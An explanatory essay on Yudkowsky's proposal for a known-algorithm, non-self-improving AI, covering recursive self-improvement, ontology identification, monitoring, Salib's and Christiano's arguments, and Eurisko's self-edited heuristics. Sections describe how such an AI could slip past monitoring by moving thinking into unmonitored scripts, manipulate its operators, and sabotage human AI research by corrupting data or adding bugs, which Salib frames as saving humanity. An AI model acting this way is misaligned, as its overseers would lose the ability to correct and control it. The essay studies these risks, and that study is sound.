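# Building the first powerful AI from understood algorithms and barring it from improving itself

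## What was proposed, and the terms it uses

A known-algorithm non-self-improving (KANSI) design is a hypothetical type of advanced AI whose makers understand the algorithms it runs on, and which does not rewrite or extensively improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the type in 2015 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that held much of his writing on AI alignment (the problem of making powerful AI systems do what people intend). The idea is part of a debate about whether the first decisive AI will be a machine that people built and can understand, or one that had a large part in making itself.

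Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which engineers write learning programs roughly similar to deep learning, get the structure right, and run them on a computing cluster like Google's or Amazon's. The resulting system is good enough at science to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. Its advantage comes from the amount of hardware it runs on, and nobody has let it redesign its own methods. People constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. Yudkowsky expected several hard alignment problems to become much simpler in this scenario.

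He offered this as a possible scenario and did not recommend it as the only path. A project that accepts both limits gives up whatever ability self-improvement would have brought (its forgone capability), and he wrote that nobody knew whether such a project could still reach a decisive level first. That depends on how much a system can gain by modifying itself and when in its development the gains arrive. He gave this uncertainty as one of several reasons why MIRI did not limit its attention to KANSI designs.

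The date comes from a list of AI types that includes the entry. GreaterWrong's copy of the list, *Strategic AGI typology*, shows that Yudkowsky last edited it on 30 December 2015. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason across most fields instead of one. The original on Arbital lists KANSI alongside three other types: an autonomous AGI that neither needs nor accepts further direction, a task-directed AGI that pursues limited goals its users give it, and an oracle that answers questions.

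The wording of the two conditions varies between entries. In the typology, a KANSI system does not modify itself at all, and its makers understand every component algorithm. The main entry rules out only "extensive" self-modification. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* is looser still, allowing systems to modify themselves very weakly if their algorithms and representations stay mostly known and mostly stable. (A representation is the form in which a system encodes facts and concepts internally.) Read literally, the strictest version might exclude any program that keeps learning while it runs. Readers could disagree about how much change the looser versions allow.

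### Recursive self-improvement

The ban on self-improvement addresses the worry that an AI's improvements to itself could compound, a process called recursive self-improvement. Each improvement may make the AI better at improving itself, so the next one may come sooner or be larger. Improving a car does not have this effect, because the engineers who make the improvements stay the same.

A simple formula illustrates what people disagree about. Suppose a system's ability, *I*, grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *k·I^p*, where *k* is a positive constant and *p* measures how much present ability helps in finding the next improvement. If *p* = 0, the system's own ability makes no difference and growth is linear, as it might be if an outside team improved the system at a steady pace. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time, which is physically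 impossible but gives some idea of how abrupt the change might be. GreaterWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* draws the same contrast between linear and exponential gains.

*p* is not guaranteed to be high. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, expected diminishing returns when one component of a system optimizes another. The easy improvements would come early, and later ones would be less frequent and matter less. This leaves open what happens when the optimizing component improves too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each camp write down the return-on-investment curve it expected, so that it could state which versions of its assumptions the historical record had already refuted.

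*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement, which is more useful here than the growth rate. It divides any improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the content builds on itself while the improver stays roughly constant. In human culture, one of Yudkowsky's examples, knowledge made further knowledge easier to acquire and accumulated exponentially, while human brains stayed essentially the same. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content also improve the improver. Fast growth alone therefore does not show that a system is strongly self-improving.

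In the strong case, the designers also have to understand a system that keeps changing. Once an AI redesigns a component, that component is at least partly the AI's work, and the designers no longer know why every piece is there until they work it out again. If the AI also changes how it represents what it knows, the tools they built to monitor it may stop working. They would have to repeat that work after every round of changes, however quickly the AI makes them.

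It is disputed whether the loop is that strong in practice. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about it in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, and thought Engelbart's team had too little of it. Hanson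 replied that he was not sure he understood the term. If Hanson is right about where improvements come from, a KANSI project may not give up very much by refusing self-improvement.

The builders might also not fully control whether the AI improves itself. In a summary in Arbital's *By Tag*, Yudkowsky observed that people would probably want the first AGI not to improve as fast as possible, but that rapid self-improvement is a useful step towards almost any goal the machine might have. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would often have an incentive not to improve itself. It would have reason to fear a more capable system, much as people do, even one produced by its own self-improvement, and so would tend to avoid creating one. Salib grants that some AIs might be unable to recognize the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and go ahead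 safely. The argument is therefore least reassuring about a system that programs well enough to improve itself but lacks the foresight to see the danger.

### The seed AI that came first

KANSI is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's own earlier plan. He coined the term "seed AI", according to GreaterWrong's *Seed AI*, and in the 2002 paper he defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. The machine would start out primitive and help build the rest of itself.

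Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent as the default scenario. He thought a very rapid takeoff was both the most likely outcome and the one with the highest stakes. He ruled out safety measures that relied on the AI's intelligence being limited, because they might work for a while but would eventually fail. He proposed planning as a bridge engineer does, for ten times the expected traffic. This meant assuming that the AI rapidly changes its own architecture without human input, goes from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and could probably hide hostile thinking if it tried. He also required that the first version contain no error that people could not recover from.

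The same document lists human-observable thinking among the assumptions too optimistic to plan around, yet KANSI depends on it. The two positions are partly compatible, because the 2001 text is about what a planner can safely assume about AI in general, and the 2015 entry is about what a careful project might arrange for one particular AI. Still, the emphasis had changed considerably. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that AI which learns in a single domain by "prespecified learning algorithms" was highly overrated as a step towards more complex AI. In 2015 his example of a possible world-changing system was a set of learning algorithms, fixed in advance, running on a great deal of hardware.

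However, Yudkowsky did not expect a seed AI to build itself from nothing. He laid out a scale of how much of the work the machine does. At the bottom, it helps no more than an optimizing compiler, ordinary software that makes a program run faster without changing what the program does. Further up, it improves a few of its own components, and then it does a significant part of the work while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. At the last step he listed, it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. He noted that the list omitted the obvious next steps, in which the machine matches and then surpasses the programmers.

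### Carrying out orders, and a pivotal act

By 2016, MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed AGI, according to Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). A task-directed AGI is a general AI that follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. Told to paint all cars pink, it paints the cars and stops, rather than going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Yudkowsky's entry also used the term "genie" at first, according to the edit history on LessWrong.

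Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI lists known-algorithm AIs as one of three subtypes. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A machine with a limited task needs only enough power for that task, so its makers can at least consider capping its abilities. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky warned that good limits are harder to devise than they look, because a system can often derive a particular skill from more general ones. He still thought that choosing a task-directed AGI over a sovereign might reduce the difficulty of alignment from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that a task-directed AGI would continually tempt whoever gives it orders.

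The task Yudkowsky had in mind was a pivotal act, one that ends or nearly ends the period in which someone else's unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said a merely well-behaved AI would not be enough because, however well a few projects coordinated, somebody else would build a deadly AGI three months or two years later. The meaning of "pivotal" has changed since the KANSI entry used the phrase "first pivotal powerful AI". According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the word at first covered disasters as well as victories, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for events that win or greatly improve the odds. Some people who want a pivotal outcome object to the singular "act". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that an institution's willingness to carry out such an act alone is itself harmful, perhaps enough to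 outweigh the benefit.

### The learning procedure and the learned algorithm

"Known algorithms" sounds like one property. In a neural network it covers two.

A network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Programmers write the learning procedure that sets the weights, and they know every part of it. The usual procedure is gradient descent, whose core is the update rule: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*). *θ* is the full set of weights, and *L* is a score of how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient ∇*L* gives how much a slight increase in each weight would raise the error. The program moves every weight a small step, scaled by *η*, in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a great many examples.

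Training produces a set of weights that carries out some computation, such as recognizing a face or choosing a chess move. That computation is the learned algorithm. Nobody wrote it, and knowing the update rule isn't enough to tell what it is, because the same rule will produce a quite different algorithm from different data. Someone can understand gradient descent completely without knowing how a particular network reaches its answers.

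The discussion below the KANSI entry covers both levels. One unsigned comment on Arbital allows that a network under gradient descent could count as "improving itself", but holds that this doesn't change the algorithm so much that people lose track of what is going on. That is reasonable as a claim about the procedure, which stays fixed. The same comment imagines an AI whose representation is "reasonably transparent and known", so that people can monitor its thoughts. This second claim is about the learned algorithm, and knowing the procedure does not help establish it. Another commenter described an agent that starts with features its makers chose and gradually replaces them all with better ones it finds. The agent never modifies itself in the classic sense, and the commenter wondered where it belonged in the scheme.

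Ordinary training fits the description of weak self-improvement well, because a fixed program adjusts the network's weights. Since this involves no recursion, a trained network can meet the second KANSI condition. It still fails the first if its makers cannot understand what it has learned.

### Three questions for actual systems

For a hand-written program, it may be simple to say whether the algorithms are known. For a trained network, the question has to be answered separately for the learning procedure and for the algorithm the network learned. The monitoring that Yudkowsky described requires good knowledge of the learned algorithm.

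Self-improvement includes changes a system makes to itself, directly or through things it builds. Rewriting its own code clearly counts, but the boundary is hard to draw. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* covers a range from simple learning, through code rewriting and changes of goals, to organizations that improve themselves with people in the loop. A system that leaves its own code alone might still write a better program and hand its thinking over to it, much as people, who cannot rewire their brains for arithmetic, made calculators. When a company uses one model to help design the next, Yudkowsky's 2002 scale can help assess how much of the improvement comes from the machine.

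Whether a project that accepts both limits could still be first depends on its competition, on how much it loses by doing without the machine's help or refusing results it cannot understand, and on how much of that loss extra hardware can make up. A lead of a few months might cover a small loss. If self-improvement brings large gains early, a careful project could keep to both limits and finish too late for its AI to prevent anything.

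## The 2015 design: understood algorithms on a very large cluster

Yudkowsky expected a KANSI design to simplify three problems in particular. The first is reflective stability, which means that a system keeps its goals and methods of thinking even when it can change them. The second is ontology identification, or finding the things people care about inside the AI's own model of the world. The third is limiting abilities that could be dangerous. Arbital's entry on KANSI lists the three problems without giving reasons, but related entries on the site give most of the argument.

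The argument is roughly that engineers who know the algorithms also know what form the system's knowledge takes, so they can find where a particular concept is stored and attach an instruction or an alarm to it. As long as nothing rewrites the algorithms, the concept stays where they found it and the alarm keeps working. People can then see what the system is thinking about and keep it away from certain subjects. The argument may fail at the first step for a trained network, because its makers may know only the learning procedure and not what form the network's knowledge takes.

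### Finding diamond inside the machine

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a deliberately simple case, in which an AI's job is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal avoids any argument about human values because the amount of diamond is crisply defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI also has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes several other difficulties.

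Even so, the programmers might be wrong about what matter is ultimately made of. Or they might know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find what represents it in the AI's model of the world.

AIXI, a theoretical agent, shows why it is hard to locate something, such as diamonds, in an AI's model of the world. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives the most weight to those that have predicted best. Suppose it observes a room through a webcam. The designers know that each program's outputs are predictions of the webcam's signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. Even if one program contains an atom-by-atom model of the room, there is no general rule for locating the diamonds in it. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could build a device that takes over the webcam and supplies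 those pictures.

The programmers could instead fix the representation in advance. The entry imagines an AI that learned atomic physics from its programmers and stores every atom as a small token. Carbon tokens have the type number 6, and each token comes with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal is then easy to write down:

*U*(*w*) = the number of type-6 tokens in world *w* whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens.

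The AI picks the action with the highest expected *U*, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible. The entry calls this agent AIXI-atomic because it can only consider worlds made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900.

A known representation makes this kind of goal possible, since a programmer can read it and check it. The goal would fail in our universe because atoms have parts, and no world that AIXI-atomic can consider directly describes the results of experiments in quantum physics. The simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

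Letting the AI believe in quantum worlds would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it gives them probability 1 − *ε*, but its goal gives every such world the same score *c*, because none of them contains a type-6 token. The expected score of an action *a* is then

*E*[*U* | *a*] = (1 − *ε*)·*c* + *ε*·*E*[*U* | *a*, atomic world].

The first term is the same whatever the AI does, so the second alone determines which action it chooses, even if *ε* is one in a billion. The AI would behave as if it had ruled out quantum worlds. More evidence for quantum physics shrinks *ε* without changing which action ranks highest.

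A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep counting them as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Identifying carbon by its six protons also leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The original definition did not mention neutrons, so somebody has to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

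The AI could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is a concept in its model too. If it represents programmers as things made of carbon tokens, and the new model has no carbon tokens, it may not be able to identify anyone to ask.

### What a steady representation would provide

New physics is an unusual cause of this problem. A realistic AI would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep finding more efficient ways to store what it knows. According to Arbital's entry, the AI would probably find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. The type-6 token could disappear when the AI makes a routine change to its model.

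The remark about KANSI comes near the end of the entry, in what look like rough notes. Programmers might be able to solve the problem in practice if they could read the updates to the AI's representation fast enough, if routine updates left some levels of the model unchanged, or if there were a defined relation between the old version and the new one. The most hopeful case in the notes is a "nonrecursive genie with known algorithms", meaning a task-directed AI that does not improve itself. Its makers might know its representation and know that the representation would not change suddenly. The system might also accept correction by default while they were still working the representation out. The notes therefore list ontology identification among the problems that a project is more likely to avoid in practice.

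These are modest claims. The word "suddenly" matters because it allows the representation to change, as long as people get enough time to find the concept again.

The entry suggests that software could do some of the work of finding diamond in the model. A program would identify diamond by its description instead of its location, searching for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. Programmers could rerun the search after every update, but they would need to understand the representation well enough to guess what diamond would look like in it. The search fails if the new model contains nothing that fits the description.

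The diamond example also helps with the reader's question about an agent that gradually replaces its starting features with better ones, because a goal or an alarm might have relied on any feature it discards. Engineers can probably keep up if the agent replaces features slowly and each new one is clearly related to the old one. If it replaces most of them overnight, they are about as badly off as if it had rewritten its code. For monitoring, the speed of a change and whether people can follow it matter more than whether it counts as self-modification.

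A commenter below the ontology entry thought the problem was an artifact of the diamond example. The commenter considered it an obvious dead end to write a model of the world by hand and point to the carbon in it, and argued that an AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection was serious and reported that Nick Bostrom had independently raised it. Everyone the commenter had pressed at MIRI fell back on some subtler justification, which the commenter had never seen in print.

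If this is right, a KANSI design deserves less credit for avoiding the problem, because a good learning system might never have it. The objection weakens the case for monitoring less, because the people watching an AI may lose track of where it stores the concept "diamond" even if the AI keeps perfect track of what the concept refers to.

### Keeping the system away from certain subjects

In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes a safe limit as one where the system does not run a dangerous search. The alternative is to let it run the search and try to ensure an acceptable answer. An AI that never looks for ways to manipulate its operators is safer than one that finds some and is supposed to reject them. But this kind of limit requires someone to be able to tell what a search is about before it starts.

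General intelligence makes this difficult. An AGI would not have one handmade module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so engineers could not just build one of them weaker. Yudkowsky mentioned people who proposed removing an AI's "drive" or "emotion" to limit its ambition, and he presumed that they were not picturing the standard kind of agent, which picks whichever action has the highest expected score. He thought designers need a good understanding of the processes inside the system to know which abilities can be separated. A KANSI project would have that understanding, but even engineers who understood an architecture completely might find that it uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes.

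Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the idea to minds. A behaviorist genie is a task-directed AI that cannot model minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. Without this restriction, the AI might model its programmers well enough to manipulate them. If it simulated people in enough detail, the simulations might themselves be people whom it could harm. It might also reason about distant superintelligences, and a good understanding of minds would make it easier for the AI to improve its own mind. An AI that understood only matter and technology could still carry out some kinds of pivotal act.

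The entry describes two ways to build such a system that show what "much simpler" might mean in practice. A genie that can modify itself would have to detect when a problem was turning into a problem about minds. It might also need a test that reliably recognizes when a computation is not a person, and nobody has such a test. The test would need to have no loopholes and cover every subprogram and every change the genie might make to itself, while still letting through enough harmless computations to build a working AI.

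In the KANSI version, the system would already use a limited set of model types that its makers know and monitor. People would have to approve each new subject before the system could think about it, and they would never approve the subject of manipulating its programmers. This would reduce most of an unsolved theoretical problem to having staff maintain a list of approved subjects.

According to the entry, the AI might try to open a new subject involving people once per second, which would require staff to make 86,400 manual checks a day. The system must also never get around the list, even by accident, but many subjects involve people indirectly, as when an AI with permission to study road traffic predicts what drivers will do.

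A commenter on the entry doubts that the restriction is worth so much effort, and would be shocked if anyone accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people, because such a fault would suggest a deeper problem that would show up elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on the restriction, but a less convincing one against using it as one precaution among several, because an AI with a hidden fault can probably do less damage if it is bad at predicting its operators.

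### What Yudkowsky assumed about AI systems

The comment about gradient descent below Arbital's KANSI entry also most fully describes the circumstances in which the design would matter. Yudkowsky probably wrote it. The archive doesn't name commenters, and this comment mentions "Eliezer" in the third person, but the reply to it begins "You often say this".

In the comment's scenario, AGI becomes possible when engineers can build "a big thing" from parts vaguely like deep belief networks, which were early deep neural networks trained one layer at a time. The engineers would run existing algorithms, or minor variations on them, on a vast amount of computing power. The comment also assumes that a representation transparent enough to monitor would be easy to obtain, and that the project would need neither a huge research effort to make its monitoring tools survive self-improvement nor the AI's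 help to build them.

Yudkowsky did not explain in the comment why a system of this kind would be so easy to read. Running the same algorithms on more hardware keeps the learning procedure familiar, but it also lets the system learn more, which gives people more to interpret. The whole case for monitoring depends on the system being easy to read, and Yudkowsky gave less support for this assumption than for any other.

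He was more cautious about competition, saying that KANSI matters if a large organization can forgo certain kinds of AI help without falling behind a medium-sized one with fewer resources. The large organization might also have a realistic lead in algorithms. This comparison favors the careful project, which has more hardware and perhaps better algorithms, and it leaves out a careless rival of the same size.

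The comment also narrows the ban on AI help. The project would refuse help that made important parts of the system very hard to understand, or that produced algorithms to which its existing work on transparency and control did not apply. On that reading, it could presumably accept a faster way to multiply matrices from an AI if engineers could check it. The project would then give up less capability than it would by refusing all AI help.

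### The calculator objection

Forbidding an AI to edit itself may not be enough. People built calculators because they plan and do not always think the way they would like to. Arbital's entry warns that a KANSI system might build similar tools from whatever it finds around it.

The risk depends on the gap between how the system thinks and how it would prefer to think. The system has little reason to build anything if the gap is small, but if it is large, almost any programming environment offers a way around the ban, and each step may look harmless. Most supervisors would approve a script that does sums faster, for example. But the more thinking the system moves into its scripts, the less of it happens in the representation people can read. An alarm on the type-6 token won't go off if the planning happens in a separate program that uses its own tokens. Arbital's behaviorist genie has the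 same weakness, since it might model people outside the parts its makers monitor.

Yudkowsky saw two possible responses. The makers could supervise the system constantly and accept that they might still miss some cases. Or they could design it so that the gap stays small, which requires research on reflective stability and corrigibility (an AI's disposition to accept correction and not work around the people in charge of it). He therefore thought that people who wanted to build a KANSI agent should probably still study reflective stability, which means the design requires some of the theory it was supposed to make unnecessary.

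More ability helps with nearly any goal, so slow arithmetic would not be the system's only reason to get around the ban. Yudkowsky wrote in *Limited AGI* that the makers would presumably have to counter the pull towards more ability "all over the place". A rule against editing its own code would not stop the system from acquiring more hardware or persuading somebody to improve it.

Peter Salib's argument that an AI would have reason to fear self-improvement supports the opposite conclusion. Salib, a law professor, wrote the first version in May 2023 and published it with Lawfare a year later; the 2026 version is a reprint. He says he is speaking metaphorically and means only that a capable system with goals would act as if it had fears and reasons.

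He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a more capable one. If its objective rewards each machine for the clips that it makes itself, giving the new AI a copy of that objective would create a rival for the same metal. If both machines instead share a single objective, they may still learn different goals from it. The first might have come to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards during training, while the second finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The first machine would then see the second as a dangerous failure. Rewriting its own code would carry the same risk, because the rewritten version might have different goals and no wish to change back.

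Real systems have learned the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests with keys in a training environment where keys were always scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

How much this restrains an AI depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and giving an improved version the right goals. Salib thinks they will most likely arrive in that order. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better agent might pursue different ones, which is enough to recognize the risk. Building an improved AI with the right goals is harder than just building an improved AI. He therefore predicts that once AIs reach roughly human ability, progress will level off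 for a time, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

The argument hardly applies to calculators, because it concerns successors whose goals might conflict with the original's, and a calculator has no goals. Salib concedes that faster hardware would be a relatively limited and low-risk form of self-improvement, but adds that people might notice an AI trying to build a semiconductor factory. They would be less likely to notice a script. He also excludes narrow tools that have no model of their own goals, because people using such tools to improve AI is not self-improvement in his sense, although he calls it a serious danger.

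KANSI faces a further difficulty, because the restraint that Salib describes would be weakest in the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind. Salib's paper-clip AI cannot simply copy its real goals into a successor, because they are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. He notes that this is true of current machine learning but might not hold for every possible AI. A KANSI system is supposed to be an exception, with a representation that people can read. If they can read it, a capable system probably can too, and it would then have a better chance of passing its goals on intact.

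Salib suggests that AIs that recognized the danger of improving themselves might also stop people from building better AI, by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. It would be a serious failure for a KANSI project, because the makers have to be able to correct and replace the system.

### Self-modification and AI that designs AI

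The longest objection below the KANSI entry denies that self-modification is a useful category. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose blog on AI control was also on Arbital, probably wrote it. The writer mentions having pointed out that there can't be many big productivity gains before earlier thinking about AI becomes obsolete, and Christiano makes that argument in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

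The critic saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems doing the work of AI design. Engineers already rely on powerful computational tools, which will keep improving until people can no longer contribute. Depending on the tools, people might understand the systems they build better or worse. A project that does without AI help has therefore chosen a less efficient kind of AI, and everyone else has to agree not to use the more efficient kind. The critic thought such plans were clearly doomed unless the whole world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire. An AI that designs a successor against its makers' wishes did not seem like a special case to the critic, who argued that the makers have already lost once their AI is doing things they don't want.

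The reply, which is probably Yudkowsky's, is that AI would help more with capability than with alignment. He thought alignment was the harder problem in general. Eurisko, a program that rewrote some of its own rules, improved itself somewhat, but Douglas Lenat, who wrote it, had to handle every problem of control himself. Yudkowsky thought it extremely probable that AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment unless somebody had already solved the whole problem.

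The critic accepted part of this. People can test an improvement in AI design by running it and measuring the result, but they may have no way to test alignment work except to ask a human. Human feedback might become the bottleneck, either because AI is so fast and cheap or because its work is beyond what people can judge. People could then keep a comparative advantage in alignment, though AI might still help. If alignment is harder than capability, AI assistance would speed up work on both without changing which stays ahead. The critic's considered claim was that if people can align one year's systems, using those systems to help design the next year's should not make alignment much harder.

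Part of the disagreement is about how many risky steps there are. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the worry that each self-modification might carry an independent chance of catastrophe. If that chance is *q*, the probability of surviving *n* modifications is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, a system would survive ten modifications about 90% of the time, and a thousand about 0.004% of the time. Proofs were attractive for a system that would rewrite itself many times because statistical testing leaves some risk at every step and a mathematical proof need not, although a proof is only as good as its axioms. A KANSI design addresses the same worry by keeping *n* close to zero.

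Christiano thought that *n* was small in any case. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply to 1.3^10, or nearly fourteen times the original efficiency, and by then the improved AI can redo the work that went into the first one. He concluded that people should think in terms of tens of changes, not billions. An AI could also save up small changes and release them in 30% batches, which he estimated would slow progress by less than a quarter. Earlier versions could monitor later ones. He added that the worrying errors are unusual, because they have to change the system's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended.

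His essay argues that an AI that shares our values and judges as well as we do would weigh the creation of a successor about as well as we would. That seems right, but a KANSI system is not meant to be such an AI. It may be safe only because it has a narrow task and people watching it. A behaviorist genie would be an especially poor choice to design its own successor, since it could not understand minds well enough to check whether the new system was modeling them. A successor would not automatically have these limits, so the year-to-year claim is weaker for a KANSI system than for one with good judgment of its own.

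The critic seems to have the better case about the category itself. The project needs to avoid any component that its engineers don't understand, whether the AI built it into itself or into a different system, or a separate tool produced it. Yudkowsky already draws roughly this line when he describes what the project gives up.

### What depends on a fast takeoff

Much of this argument holds however fast AI improves. A system can find a better way to store the concept of diamond during slow, ordinary learning, and an alarm on the old version will still fail. AI can also help capability more than alignment without a fast takeoff. If it adds a little to capability every year and nothing to alignment, the gap widens slowly, though people have longer to respond.

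A calculator is different in that an AI could build one during a slow takeoff too, but the speed of takeoff affects how much harm a missed one can do. The critic below Arbital's entry tried to reconstruct the worry as a story where a project holds off every outside competitor, then produces competitors inside its own AI that soon become powerful enough to threaten the project. He thought this required an extreme view of takeoff speed, and he was mostly right. If an unapproved tool makes the system 2% better and the next gain takes months, supervisors have many chances to find it. But his story also allows the internal competitors to hide while they grow. They wouldn't need to grow quickly in that case, so a slow takeoff helps only if the monitoring works.

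Large gains from self-improvement would make the ban a serious handicap, but they are also the reason to have it. If they never come, the ban prevents little. KANSI would be both practical and worthwhile if better hardware first brought known algorithms to a pivotal level, and the large gains from self-improvement became available only later.

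## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that rewrote themselves

Two programs suggest roughly how much a project loses by banning self-modification. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976, and by the early 1980s the program was writing and revising its own rules for making discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, uses a language model to edit the software around that model. Neither is nearly as powerful as the system Yudkowsky had in mind, but both did some of what a KANSI design forbids, and their developers recorded what went wrong.

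### Rules that could change other rules

Eurisko ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called them "compiled hindsight", because they store past lessons that steer a program towards promising ideas and away from poor ones. One of Eurisko's heuristics was to try generalizing any operation that had often worked.

Lenat's previous program, AM, used a fixed collection of heuristics to explore mathematics. It did well for a while and then ran out of useful things to find. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this apparently happened because AM couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it had uncovered. AM had seemed to promise a generation of automated super-mathematicians, but Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that none appeared.

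Lenat's answer, described in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), was a program that studied heuristics the way AM had studied numbers. The program stored its knowledge in records called units, each with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game had slots for its type, who had created the record and when, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The unit for energy guns had two such scores. The score for the guns themselves fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that thick enough armor made a ship immune to them. The score for how useful the record was to think with fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent some time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned little.

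A heuristic was a unit too, so one heuristic could edit another as it would edit a weapon. In each cycle, the program chose a topic, took the most promising task from that topic's list, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and then reviewed the results and updated its records.

Lenat described one sequence that began with H12, a heuristic that had worked many times. Because of that record, Eurisko applied another heuristic to generalize it. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task, and Eurisko replaced an AND in that test with an OR. The new version passed the test much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalizing the relevance test at all. Most of these rules were probably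 too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded how well they worked. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of the one about the relevance test.

This is a small case of what Yudkowsky's 2002 paper calls strong self-improvement. The surviving rules changed how Eurisko would edit its heuristics from then on, so its method of improving itself had also improved.

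### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Over a hundred pages of rules covered the costs and trade-offs. A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten possible values each, which allows about 10^50 designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat manually added 146 concepts about the game. He later told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played it by hand.

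Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to the design that the game's creators had calculated to be best. Eurisko changed the fleet, at first at random, and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which could explain the win. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The rules that did well then guided the next round of changes.

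The fleet that Eurisko entered in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent's twenty ships sank fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five. Four exchanges later, the opponent had no ships left. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy kept missing. A losing player could leave such a ship at the front, withdraw the others for repairs, and in effect start the battle again.

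Eurisko won, and the organizers changed the rules. The change made many of its specific designs illegal or useless, but its more general lessons still applied. One was that the best choice in this game is usually nearly extreme. The program then designed a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships and won the 1982 tournament too.

Lenat acknowledged that these were mostly loopholes in the game's rules and had little to do with naval strategy. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not consider this a fault, because he wanted to win the tournament. The same skill at finding loopholes would be a problem in a system whose rules were meant to keep it safe.

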